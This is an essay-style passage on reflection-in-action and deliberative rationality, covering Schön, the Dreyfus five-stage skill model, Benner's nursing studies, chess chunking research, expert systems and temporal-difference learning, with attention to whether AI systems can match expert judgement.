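# Reflection-in-action and deliberative rationality in people and in AI systems

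## What the claim says and where it comes from

Reflection-in-action and deliberative rationality are two names for what skilled people do when routine methods aren't enough. Donald Schön, who taught urban planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used "reflection-in-action" for rethinking a task while there is still time to change how it turns out. The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who taught philosophy and engineering at Berkeley, used "deliberative rationality" for the way an expert tests an intuition before relying on it. The political philosopher John Rawls had earlier used the same phrase for the careful choice of a plan of life. The Dreyfuses aimed their account at the artificial intelligence (AI) of the 1980s from the start, while Schön turned to computers later. People now use both accounts to argue that machines may take over routine work, but that new problems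 needing an immediate answer will stay with people.

Schön (1983), in *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, retells a case from an eye doctor's own account. The doctor had a patient with both uveitis (an inflammation inside the eye) and glaucoma. The treatment for each disease made the other worse, and the patient arrived already taking doses too weak to cure either but strong enough to do harm. No medical text described the combination. The doctor stopped all treatment and waited. The uveitis, a parasitic infection, persisted in a much milder form. The glaucoma disappeared, so the treatment must have caused it. The doctor then resumed treatment with very small quantities of drugs, aiming only for enough relief to let the patient go back to work, not for a cure. The case illustrates a way of working but doesn't test it, since nobody knows how a colleague or a computer would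 have managed the same patient.

### What Schön was arguing against

Technical rationality is Schön's name for the view that professionals work by applying scientific theory to problems that are already defined. *Technical rationality in Schön's reflective practice* (Kinsella, 2007) quotes his phrase for practitioners on this view, "instrumental problem solvers". The view often fits. A physician who recognises measles can look up what to do, and a nutritionist who finds a diet short of the amino acid lysine can recommend a supplement. Schön traced the view to positivism, the nineteenth-century doctrine that empirical science is the only source of positive knowledge of the world. American universities absorbed that doctrine, and their professional schools followed it by teaching basic science first, then applied science, and then practical skills.

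Schön objected that this account starts too late, because someone has to decide what the problem is before anyone can solve it. He called this problem setting. Engineers know how to build a road, but deciding which road to build involves connected questions of geography, money and politics. If the finished road wrecks a neighbourhood, the planners have to decide again what the problem is. Pharmacology gave the doctor in the eye clinic no basis for giving up on a cure and aiming instead for a patient who could work.

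Kinsella warns against reading this as hostility to research, because Schön questioned how far research-based knowledge applies in practice but did not propose discarding it. Kinsella also reports Schön as suggesting that 85 percent of practice falls outside the textbook, a figure that deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The 1983 text gives it as "80 or 85 percent", and it is the same eye doctor's impression of his or her own patients.

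The claim's other source is the idea of tacit knowledge, meaning what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi, who coined the phrase "tacit knowing", pointed out that we can pick a familiar face out of a million without being able to say how. Schön's example, in *Designing as reflective conversation with the materials of a design situation* (1992), is a touch typist who cannot say offhand where the letters are but finds the T by starting to type, even on an imaginary keyboard. Tacit knowledge mattered a good deal for the AI of the time because programmers built "expert systems" from rules they collected from specialists, who could not supply rules they were unable to state.

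Schön builds on this by arguing that professionals mostly act on tacit knowledge, and that a surprise makes them question it, see the situation in a new way, and try out the new view by acting on it. The Dreyfuses described how people with experience stop following rules and immediately see what to do. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, quote their summary that "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions; they do what normally works". When experts feel unsure and have time, they use deliberative rationality to examine the intuition itself.

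### The machines in question

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a huge quantity of text to predict what comes next. *An Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models in Clinical Nursing* describes such models as neural networks with billions to trillions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Nobody types in rules about nursing, so the old difficulty of getting specialists to state their rules does not arise in the same form.

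A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can try an approach and abandon it. An agent is an AI system that acts in steps. It runs a search or a piece of code, reads the result, and uses it to pick the next step. Engineers sometimes speak of an agent's "reflection". In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, the word covers evaluating outcomes and monitoring the agent's own behaviour, for instance by flagging missing data or unusual patterns of action. These checks are useful but much narrower than what Schön meant, because an agent could do all of them without checking whether it was working on the right problem.

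### Now, never, or ought not

The claim combines three assertions, each less precise than it sounds: that the problem is novel, that someone must solve it in real time, and that people will therefore keep the work.

Novelty comes in degrees. The eye doctor knew both diseases well but had never seen them together, which is less demanding than facing something entirely unknown. "Real time" need not mean fast. Schön's term is the "action-present", the period when action can still make a difference, which may be seconds for a lawyer in court or months in an antitrust case. The eye doctor's experiment consisted of waiting, so many slow machines could have kept up. Ability alone does not determine who keeps the work. An employer may give a task to a machine that does it worse because the machine is cheap, and a legislature may reserve a task for people even though machines do it better.

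Writers also differ over how long they expect the limit to last. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* makes a claim about the present: on current evidence, performance close to a physician's is "plausible only in narrow, well-defined clinical tasks" with stable conditions and measurable endpoints. Schön pictured this divide as a "high, hard ground" where technique works, above a swamp where the important problems are. In *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), two computer scientists who draw on Schön, called reflection "utterly missing from current mainstream AI". They sketched a design for supplying it, so they evidently saw the gap as an engineering problem. They were writing in April 2023, more than a year before the first commercial reasoning models.

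A health professional interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* went much further, saying that clinical judgement draws on what patients leave unsaid, how they look, and twenty years of similar cases: "No algorithm processes all of that. And it never will." *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports a similar argument, that AI "will never be able to fully master" the human skills that care requires. Neither gives a reason why the limit should be permanent. A long list of what goes into a judgement shows only that the judgement is complicated.

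In this dispute, claims that computers cannot yet do something have turned into claims that they never will. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told the BBC in 2017 that Hubert Dreyfus had in effect said computers would "never play good chess because they can't have intuition". *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)* reproduces the remark under the heading "Fact-checking". A statement about the chess programs of the 1960s and a statement about all possible chess programs can sound much the same, but later machines refuted only the statement about all possible programs.

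### Who says it today

Sarah Blackmore, an executive director at Social Work England, the profession's regulator, makes several versions of the claim in one short article, *Innovation, AI and social work practice* (Blackmore, 2026). Blackmore says of building relationships with people in trouble, "I am not worried about AI replacing that, because it can't", and of the tools themselves, "They do not reason, they cannot feel and they cannot plan." Yet a few lines earlier Blackmore calls them "not rational thinking entities (although that may yet come)", and by the end credits the profession with qualities that "no amount of artificial intelligence can replace". The remark in brackets leaves open a possibility that the last phrase rules out, at least as far as thinking goes. "Cannot plan" was already out of date in March 2026, when reasoning models routinely wrote out plans and agents carried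 them out.

In *From data to meaning*, a paper on nursing, Alves and Alves (2025) start from Aristotle's *phronesis*, practical wisdom about what is fitting in a particular case. They write that AI may add knowledge and automate tasks, but that the synthesis that makes up practical wisdom "remains irreducibly human". They argue that people acquire practical wisdom only by exercising it, so a device that supplies the answers deprives nurses of the practice, even if the answers are right. They cite Lois Forer, an American judge who resigned when sentencing guidelines left too little to deliberate about. The loss of practice is a serious reason for nurses to keep deliberating themselves, but it would apply even if the machine were flawless, so it cannot show that a machine is incapable of the synthesis. Alves and Alves also grant that AI may outperform human judgement in some domains. The doctors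 in *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians* similarly thought that AI may support reflection, but that reflection must stay anchored in human responsibility.

Rousse and Scapini, writing from within the Dreyfus tradition, expect people to go on guiding and answering for AI's work "in ways no algorithm can automate". They also ask whether this role might be only a stage towards fuller automation, and say that depends partly on what society does with the technology. Teachers' bodies also appeal to accountability. Education International's *Education unions demand a human-centred AI* reports a keynote speaker naming human relationships, professional judgement and accountability as "qualities that AI cannot replace". Accountability is an odd item to list with judgement, because whether anyone can hold a machine to account is a question for law and institutions, however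 well the machine judges.

The sociologist Nathan Glazer had ranked social work and teaching among the "minor" professions because their aims shift and they have no settled science to apply. Schön reversed that ranking by treating messy, shifting situations as central to professional skill. Nurses took up the idea enthusiastically, and Kinsella reports that in 1999 the British Department of Health made reflective practice part of their continuing development. People who have learned to describe their profession's expertise in these terms will naturally defend it in the same terms, which explains the claim's popularity but is not evidence for or against it.

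Test results do not easily settle the matter. *From knowledge to judgment* tracked language models over three years on China's national nurse licensing examination. By 2025 the leading systems scored above the approximate pass mark. Of the best models' errors, 43 percent involved clinical reasoning and 27 percent involved prioritising, and the study concludes that human nursing expertise has "irreplaceable value". But these percentages show only what kinds of mistakes the models made, not how often they made them or how often nurses get the same questions wrong.

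It is also possible to support training people for the unexpected without having a theory of what machines will never do. In *Cultivating adaptive expertise in critical care*, Teng, Tsuei and colleagues (2026) ask intensive-care units to prepare staff for novelty under time pressure. They worry that an AI-written handover note could read smoothly but omit a patient's rising need for blood-pressure drugs.

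### Same result, different route

Much of the disagreement is about what a machine would have to match. In the 1992 paper, Schön distinguished two standards. Functional equivalence means producing results as good as a person's, or better, by whatever means. Schön likened it, "more or less", to the Turing test, which a machine passes if its answers could come from a person. Phenomenological equivalence means reproducing how people actually go about the task.

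Schön borrowed the example of finding a parallelogram's area from the psychologist Max Wertheimer. A program that multiplies base by height is right every time. A student who has never met the problem has to look at the figure until they notice that a line dropped from one corner cuts off a triangle, and that moving this triangle to the other end makes a rectangle, whose area they already know how to find. The program passes the functional test but fails the phenomenological one, because whoever supplied the formula had already seen the figure this way, so the program didn't have to. Schön accused AI researchers of habitually overlooking this step. He called the habit "historical revisionism", by which he meant reading back into the start of a process what emerges only at its end.

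Schön thought that to work as designers do, a computer would need a sense of quality comparable to a designer's, aims that change as the drawing develops, and the ability to notice unintended consequences. He did not see how a program without these could match designers' results, unless it stayed inside "a single, prestructured and constant design world", or a set of such worlds with fixed translations between them. He did not prove this, but it can be tested. If AI systems regularly matched professionals on open-ended work whose terms nobody had fixed in advance, Schön would have been wrong about the results programs could achieve, however the systems worked internally.

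Few current versions of the claim specify what would count against them. *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning* is an exception. It proposes that a clinician's experience of the encounter with a patient matters for psychological diagnosis. It says this proposal would be weakened if AI systems drew up and revised accounts of individual patients with comparable quality, using only what the interaction makes available. That result would not show whether the systems experienced anything.

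### Simon's answer

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, denied that intuition was any obstacle to machines. He wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". An expert has many patterns stored in memory. A cue in the situation brings up the matching pattern, along with what the expert knows about such cases. The expert notices only the outcome, which is why it feels like insight. A machine can go through the same steps.

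Polanyi's own example turned out to support Simon. People still cannot explain how they recognise a face, but software now does it by learning from examples. In a late-2023 survey of a convenience sample of the German public, 57.8 percent said they used facial recognition at least once a year (Durdova, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*). A machine may therefore be able to learn a tacit skill even though nobody can dictate it to a programmer. The psychologist Fernand Gobet has since developed a view close to Simon's, in which recognition guides a selective search through possible moves. According to Rousse and Scapini, he has argued that the Dreyfuses badly underrate this search.

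Schön disagreed with Simon about a different step, defining the problem. Simon wanted a science of design modelled on optimisation, and gave the example of finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional needs, stays under 2,000 calories a day and includes rutabaga no more than once a week. A computer can solve that easily, but only after someone has decided to minimise cost and set the limit on rutabaga. Schön objected that the method applies only to "well-formed problems already extracted from situations of practice". Recognition can explain how the eye doctor knew uveitis and glaucoma on sight, but it is harder to say what pattern the doctor was matching in deciding to stop treating both.

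## How practice turns rules into intuition: the Dreyfus model

Simon and the Dreyfuses agreed that experts grasp a familiar situation almost at once and that this ability takes years of practice, but they disagreed about what the practice changes. The Dreyfuses described a series of stages in which learners begin by following rules someone else supplies and end by acting in ways they often cannot explain.

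Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) first set out the stages in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, a report funded by the US Air Force. They argued that people who learn from instruction come to depend less on abstract principles and more on concrete cases. This reversed the view, which they associated with the psychologist Jean Piaget, that people become more proficient by moving from the concrete to the abstract. The brothers compared performers' descriptions of their own learning, such as David Sudnow's account of learning to improvise jazz, and added interviews with pilots and material from flight manuals, but they ran no experiments of their own.

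The Dreyfus brothers distrusted laboratory studies, with some reason. In one study they cited, judges followed the published guidelines when they knew psychologists were testing them, but in court they relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. The brothers did borrow one experimental result, from psychologists who gave 24 people a logical puzzle about which items to turn over to check a rule. Seven people solved it when the items carried arbitrary symbols, and 22 did when the same puzzle was about stamps on sealed letters. Familiar material evidently helps people reason. But the experiment compared two versions of a task, not learners at different points in their training, so it is no evidence for the model's stages.

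The 1980 list of stages was novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery, where "mastery" meant moments of total absorption. By their 1986 book *Mind Over Machine*, the brothers had added an "advanced beginner" stage and made expertise the fifth and last. Mastery later returned as a sixth stage with a different meaning. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) gives the fullest recent version of the model and uses a driver as one of its running examples.

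### One driver, five stages

A novice driver works with what the Dreyfuses call context-free features, which anyone can recognize without having driven, such as the number on the speedometer. The instructor gives rules for acting on them, such as how far to stay behind the next car at a given speed or how long to signal before changing lanes. Following these rules still takes know-how from elsewhere, since nobody gives a learner a rule for working out that what the mirror shows is behind the car. Novices concentrate on following the rules and can blame a bad result on them, so they feel fairly detached from the outcome. The rules also fail quite often, as when another, distracted driver veers into the lane and there is no time to signal before moving over.

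With experience on the road, the learner becomes an advanced beginner and starts to notice things such as the sound of a racing engine or the tilt of another driver's head over a phone. An instructor can point these out but cannot define them for someone who has never experienced them. Rousse and Dreyfus call them situational aspects, and they call advice that refers to them a maxim. One such maxim is to keep back when a nearby driver is looking down at a phone. Driving now gets harder because the learner has more to notice and more rules to apply, but no sense of which ones matter most. Even a routine trip can feel overwhelming.

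The competent driver chooses a perspective, a goal that separates what is relevant from what isn't. Someone who has decided to get there fast attends to lanes, lights and traffic, and can ignore the scenery and, unless it rains, the open sunroof. Often no rule determines which perspective to choose, so the driver has to take responsibility for the choice. On a motorway off-ramp, the competent driver considers the car's speed, the road surface and the distance to other cars, decides to slow down, and then works out how. The driver feels relieved after getting round smoothly and unsettled after having to swerve.

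Rousse and Dreyfus think people learn much of the skill from these feelings. Satisfaction after a success makes the same perspective more likely to come to mind next time, and disappointment makes it less likely. They also say many people stop at this stage. Rules and plans are comfortable, and competent performers may stick to a plan when another would serve them better.

At the proficient stage, people see a situation from a perspective they haven't deliberately chosen, which Rousse and Dreyfus call an intuitive perspective. Approaching a curve in the rain, the proficient driver feels "in the seat of his pants" that the car is going too fast. He still has to decide whether to brake, take his foot off the accelerator, or just ease the pressure on it. According to Rousse and Dreyfus, learning which reactions work takes longer because there are far more ways to react to a situation than to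 see it. Even so, the proficient driver is safer than the competent one, who has to spend time working out that there is a problem.

The expert driver no longer makes even that last decision. The driver senses that the car is going too fast and lifts their foot off the accelerator at the same moment, and may be unable to say afterwards what prompted it. Rousse and Dreyfus summarize the five stages in a table, which uses "experienced" to describe a perspective that comes to the performer without being chosen.

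| Stage | What the performer notices | Perspective | Choice of action | Involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Context-free features | None | Analytic | Detached |
| Advanced beginner | Context-free and situational | None | Analytic | Detached |
| Competent | Context-free and situational | Chosen | Analytic | Detached in choosing what matters and what to do; involved in the outcome |
| Proficient | Situational and context-free | Experienced | Analytic | Involved in seeing what matters; detached in choosing what to do |
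| Expert | Situational and context-free | Experienced | Intuitive | Involved |

In the Dreyfus model, learners choose their actions by reasoning until the last stage, when they begin to choose intuitively. On this account, most learners, including quite good ones, still decide what to do by reasoning.

### Changing course without deliberating

An expert can change course in the middle of an action without choosing to. A baseball outfielder sees a fly ball as one to catch, and runs while attending to its angle and the sun. If the ball carries further than expected, the outfielder stops seeing a possible catch. The wall, the runners on base and the batter's speed, which didn't matter a moment earlier, now stand out, and the outfielder moves differently. Rousse and Dreyfus call this switch "reflexive reorientation", a term they adapt from neuroscience. They compare it to a predator giving up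 the chase and moving to block an escape route. They say an expert nurse shifts in the same way when a patient stops responding to treatment as expected.

Performers can switch only to a second perspective they have already learned from experience. Reflexive reorientation therefore explains how experts cope with familiar kinds of surprise. The eye doctor whose patient had uveitis and glaucoma had not learned a second perspective for that combination and had to find one.

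Mastery, in its later sense, describes people who seek new perspectives by deliberately setting aside the one that comes to them and trying another. They have not practised acting on the new perspective, so they also have to work out what to do. They usually do this in training, because their performance is likely to get worse for a while. Rousse and Dreyfus give the example of high jumper Dick Fosbury, who saw that the deep foam mats then coming into use let an athlete land safely on the back and shoulders. Fosbury won the 1968 Olympic title by jumping that way and changed the sport. His story fits the description well, but they chose it as an illustration, and one champion's experience cannot show how outstanding performers generally reach that level.

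### What the nursing studies can show

Patricia Benner, a nursing researcher, applied the model to hospital nursing, first in a 1984 book and then in a more extensive study published with two colleagues in 1996. Benner (2022) describes the method of that research in *From Novice to Mastery-II*. The team put nurses into small groups by years in practice, and two interviewers asked each group for first-person accounts of events from their work. They had each session transcribed before the next one so that they could go back over anything unclear. They also watched some of the nurses on the ward and briefly asked them about what they were doing.

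The nurses' accounts differ roughly as the model predicts. A new graduate caring for a patient with suspected sepsis described trying to carry out orders from about three doctors without understanding what any of the orders were for. The nurse felt afterwards that "nothing went right basically, except that the patient lived". Benner describes competent nurses as planning ahead and having the equipment ready, while worrying about what they might have missed. Rousse and Dreyfus cite an expert nurse from the 1996 study who knew a patient well enough to sense an approaching cardiac arrest from changes in colour, eyes and trembling, before the monitors showed any obvious change.

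The researchers also studied nurses with at least twenty years' experience who did not train newcomers and whom nobody consulted about difficult cases. These nurses tended to describe their work in terms of cause and effect, with little sense of what distinguishes good nursing from adequate nursing. Benner found that nurses who engaged poorly with patients and their problems did not become experts. Poor engagement may have held them back, but someone who never became good at a job might also stop engaging with it, and the interviews cannot establish which came first.

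The psychologists Gobet and Chassy, the sharpest critics of this work, accept in *Towards an alternative to Benner's theory of expert intuition in nursing* that nurses' intuition is real. They credit the theory with capturing the move from slow, hesitant work to fast, fluent work, and with taking emotion seriously, which research on expertise rarely does. But they object that the 1996 study assigned nurses to stages by years of experience and supervisors' opinions. Neither is a reliable measure of skill, and Benner's own twenty-year nurses illustrate the problem with counting years.

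Gobet and Chassy also point out that the method cannot show how often nurses' intuitions are wrong. A nurse who is asked for a story may well remember the hunch that saved a patient and forget several that were wrong. Gobet and Chassy also find it odd that the researchers used interviews to study knowledge that supposedly cannot be put into words. The studies are good evidence that experienced nurses describe their work differently from beginners, but it would take a different kind of study to show that the change happens in five steps.

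### Are there really stages?

Skill could grow in distinct stages or continuously, and a few measurements would look much the same either way. Telling the two apart requires measuring many learners repeatedly. Psychologists who study child development have found it difficult even with plenty of data and advanced mathematics for detecting sudden change. Gobet and Chassy say the data needed to test this in nursing do not exist.

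They also find it unclear what a stage describes. People are often fluent in one part of their field and hesitant in another, so a stage can't sensibly apply to a whole person. If it applies only to a particular behaviour, they argue, the theory loses much of its explanatory power, and it makes little sense to ask how many years a nurse needs to reach a given stage.

In *Expertise and Intuition*, a companion paper on expertise in general, Gobet and Chassy also question the Dreyfuses' claim that learners move from the abstract to the concrete. Physics students tend to go by the surface features of a problem, while experienced physicists go by the deeper principles, which is a move from the concrete to the abstract. Their objection that the model starts with rules, when people often pick up skills without any verbal instruction, has less force. The 1980 report was explicitly about learning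 from an instructor or a manual, and Rousse and Dreyfus allow that some people start by tinkering, such as musicians who play by ear before they learn any rules.

Rousse and Dreyfus answer the objection that the same person can perform both fluently and hesitantly by saying that they never assigned each person to a single stage. A performer's level "may vacillate" with the circumstances. A musician who plays expertly in small clubs may have to go back to following maxims about how far to stand from the amplifier when playing to a large audience with stage monitors and a light show. But they say a novice cannot simply jump to competence.

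This reply is plausible, but it accepts the second reading of "stage", as a label for behaviour. That leaves the model with two claims. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that people act fluently and without reflection only after a great deal of experience. The second and more interesting claim is that learners come to see what kind of situation they are in before they see what to do about it. A researcher could test this by measuring how long learner drivers take to spot a hazard and, separately, to choose a response, which interviews cannot measure.

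### Chunks and templates

Gobet and Chassy offer a rival account without stages. It grew out of research on chess, where ratings measure skill. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. Grandmasters spotted promising moves within seconds, but the way they searched differed only slightly from that of amateurs. De Groot had expected them to look further ahead and consider more possibilities. Grandmasters could also look at an unfamiliar position for about five seconds and then put 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back correctly.

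In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with three people: a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. With positions from the middle of real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master's advantage therefore came from the arrangement of the pieces rather than from an unusually good memory in general.

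Chase and Simon's explanation was the "chunk", a familiar group of pieces that the player stores and recalls as one item. If short-term memory holds about five items and a master can remember 20 pieces, each item must contain about four. They looked for the chunks by filming players as they copied a position that stayed in view. Players quickly put down several pieces, glanced back, and put down several more. In the memory test, players also placed pieces in bursts separated by longer pauses, and Chase and Simon treated a pause of more than about two seconds as a boundary between chunks.

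The study had only one player at each level, and its master did noticeably worse than de Groot's. Chase and Simon attributed this to their positions, some of which came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. When they tried nine calmer positions, the master's score rose from 62 to 81 percent. Later work corrected the result with random boards. *The Future of Expertise* (Gobet, 2018) reports a 2017 meta-analysis across many fields, which found that experts keep some advantage even with random material, presumably because a few familiar patterns occur by chance.

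Simon explained intuition as the recognition of stored patterns called chunks, each linked to a suitable move. But groups of four or five pieces seem too small to account for an expert's sense of a whole position, so Gobet and Simon added templates. A template has a fixed core, which is a large familiar pattern, and slots for details that vary. The templates they identified in chess typically hold 10 to 15 pieces. In their theory, learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds but filling a slot takes only a quarter of a second, so an expert who recognises the general pattern can take in the particulars very quickly.

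A computer program called CHREST implements parts of this theory. It learns patterns by scanning positions from master games, and it reproduces in some detail how masters look at a board and remember it. For example, its simulated eye rests on each spot for 272 milliseconds on average, compared with 260 for human masters. But a related program that chose its moves purely by recognising patterns played badly, which Gobet and Chassy take as a sign that experts also need to look ahead.

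The Dreyfuses made two objections to chunks. First, a position contains several chunks, which may suggest different moves, and Simon had not explained how a player chooses between them. Second, they thought that breaking a position into parts misdescribes what the expert sees, which they believed the brain stores as "an unanalyzable whole". The pattern-playing program partly answers the first objection by counting how many patterns favour each move and how often they have occurred together. Templates partly answer the second.

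Chase and Simon's results also bear on whether masters recognise whole positions or smaller patterns. Their master recognised four of the nine calmer positions as coming from known games, always within the first second, yet remembered them hardly better than the rest, at 83 percent against 79. One would expect a bigger difference if recognising the whole position mattered most, though nine positions and one player can't settle the question. Simon's followers often say that a chess master knows up to 100,000 patterns, while Rousse and Dreyfus use the same figure for types of position.

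Gobet (2017), in *Three views on expertise*, says the Dreyfuses rely mostly on philosophy, thought experiments, anecdotes and the reader's own intuitions, while the chunk theorists rely on experiments and simulations. Gobet is hardly neutral, but the contrast is fair for chess. It is much weaker for nursing. Gobet and Chassy themselves say it is "far from obvious" that mechanisms developed for chess will suit a profession in which emotion and human relationships matter so much. They added emotion to the theory by proposing that chunks become linked to emotional responses, but their program did not yet include this. They applied the theory to nursing by argument, without testing any nurses.

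The disagreement affects how nurses learn their job. Benner recommended teaching analytical methods to beginners and relying later on direct experience with patients. Gobet and Chassy would teach analysis at every level, and they think instructors can also break expert knowledge into parts and teach those.

### When an intuition deserves trust

Neither account covers how often an expert's intuition is right. In 2009 Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists known for opposite views of expert intuition, tried to work out when to expect it to be right. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of just one course of action, imagined whether it would work, and then carried it out or adjusted it. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement. While serving in the Israeli army in the 1950s, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure of how each would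 turn out. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were practically worthless, but he continued to feel certain.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein found that they agreed most of the time. Whether to trust an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a real opportunity to learn its regularities. The person's confidence is not a reliable guide. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* describes the second condition in more detail. A "kind" learning environment gives continuous, fast and accurate feedback, and learners must also be motivated to put in structured practice.

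Driving meets these conditions well, since a driver who takes a curve too fast finds out at once, but predicting how a person will behave often does not. Kahneman and Klein recall a 1954 review by the psychologist Paul Meehl of about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the judges had. One reason is that human judges are inconsistent. In a later study, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and the researcher built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician weighed the scores. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula always gives the same answer for the same case.

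Klein's side has a stronger nursing example than most of Benner's. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. The test provides a check on their judgement that doesn't depend on memory. At first they could not say how they knew, but when researchers took them through particular cases, the nurses identified a range of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training course. At least part of this intuition could be analysed and taught, which supports Gobet and Chassy's view over the idea that intuition is an unanalysable whole.

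The Dreyfus model describes what expertise is like for the person who has it, but Kahneman and Klein's conditions show that this experience doesn't indicate accuracy. A clinician of the kind Meehl wrote about could have years of committed practice and an immediate, unforced sense of each patient, and so match the bottom row of the table, yet still predict less well than a formula.

An environment can also change after someone has learned it. Rousse and Dreyfus give the example of American drivers in England, where traffic keeps to the left. Years of regular roads and instant feedback have given these drivers intuitions that work well at home. In England, the same intuitions can steer them into oncoming traffic, so they have to keep reminding themselves which side of the road to use.

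## Whether machines acquire intuition

The Dreyfuses developed their stages partly to explain why the computers of their day were not experts. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* likens the novice to "a computer following a program". The expert systems of the 1980s used hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. If people become experts by ceasing to rely on rules, a program made of rules should remain well below their level.

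### Rules taken from experts

MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the early 1970s, shows how such systems worked. It had about 600 rules for identifying the bacteria behind a severe infection and recommending an antibiotic. Under one rule, if a seriously burned patient's blood culture contained gram-negative, rod-shaped bacteria, MYCIN concluded that the organism was *Pseudomonas* with a certainty of 0.4 on a scale from −1 (false) to 1 (true). When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN added their certainties and subtracted the product, so 0.8 and 0.5 together made 0.9.

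Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of expert systems, thought experts follow rules without noticing, much as adults tie their shoes without thinking about the steps. But when he suggested a rule to an expert, the expert would often agree, then add that anyone who had seen enough patients or rocks would know it wasn't true. Feigenbaum complained that at this point knowledge "threatens to become ten thousand special cases".

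The Dreyfuses replied that an expert's knowledge really is thousands of special cases. They argued that an expert who has to state a rule falls back on the ones learned in school, which the expert no longer uses. A program built from those rules will beat a beginner who uses them, because it is faster and more accurate, but it will be "at best competent".

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* describes a blinded trial in which MYCIN and several human prescribers recommended treatment for the same patients, and infectious disease specialists judged the recommendations. The specialists found 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five members of the Stanford faculty. The trial had only ten cases, and a person had already examined each patient and written the summary, so it did not test whether MYCIN could pick out what was worth noticing about a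 patient. Hospitals did not adopt MYCIN, mainly because a doctor would have had to type answers to a long series of questions into a separate machine.

Other systems were used in practice. XCON, which chose the components for customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, had about 2,500 rules and had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98 percent accuracy. Its task was well defined in Schön's sense, because the customer had already specified what to build.

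The industry nevertheless shrank. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used a telephone survey to trace commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. Most had fallen out of use by 1992, while about a third were thriving. Gill found that systems were generally abandoned because users resisted them, developers left, or the company's priorities changed, rather than because of technical or economic failure. Their decline is therefore not clear evidence for the Dreyfuses' position. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, but it relied on publications, and firms are more likely to write up successes.

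Software Memories' *AI memories*, a retrospective of the industry, lists technical causes for its collapse. Large collections of rules were hard to debug and maintain, and the programs could not benefit from data. Their builders had also assumed that experts already had the rules in their heads, which is the mistake the Dreyfuses had diagnosed. The Dreyfuses were right about that assumption, but it was only one of several reasons the business collapsed.

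The Dreyfuses also underrated what a machine could do without human-like expertise. Writing in about 1997, they said master-level performance had "remained out of reach" for programs that follow masters' rules, citing Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which could beat any amateur but not a champion. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining around 200 million positions a second. No master plays that way, so the result doesn't contradict the Dreyfuses' account of human experts, but it does show that a machine can beat an intuitive expert without having intuition.

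Some writers still apply the old criticism to newer machines. Xu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Intuitive interaction flow*, cite Hubert Dreyfus in arguing that human intuition is irreplaceable, and write that machines "remain constrained by the limitations of explicit knowledge and formal rules". That describes MYCIN well, but a neural network learns from data instead of taking rules from a specialist.

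### Learning from outcomes

A neural network is made of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that together turn an input, such as a chess position, into an output, such as a move. The parameters that training adjusts are mostly the strengths of the connections between these units. AI that uses such networks is called connectionism. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) welcomed this approach in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, saying that their own model of skill had "cried out for connectionist implementation".

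Learning a skill by trial and error raises a difficulty that simple recognition does not. A program that loses a long game finds out that it lost, but not which of its forty moves was to blame. In 1988 the computer scientist Richard Sutton published a general method for dealing with this, called temporal-difference learning. The program keeps an estimate, V(s), of how much reward it can expect from situation s onwards. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, V(s) is the estimated chance of winning. After each move the program corrects the estimate:

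V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the situation the move led to, and r is any reward received on the way. The learning rate α sets how far each update corrects the estimate, and γ sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the program's earlier estimate and a new one based on r and s′.

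Suppose the current position has a value of 0.5 and the next one 0.8, with no reward for the move, α = 0.1 and γ = 1. The error is 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A tenth of that is 0.03, so the program raises the old position's value to 0.53, learning from the game before it ends. If an earlier position with a value of 0.4 leads to this one in the next game, its value rises to 0.413. Over many games, the results affect the values of earlier and earlier positions, from the final moves back to the opening.

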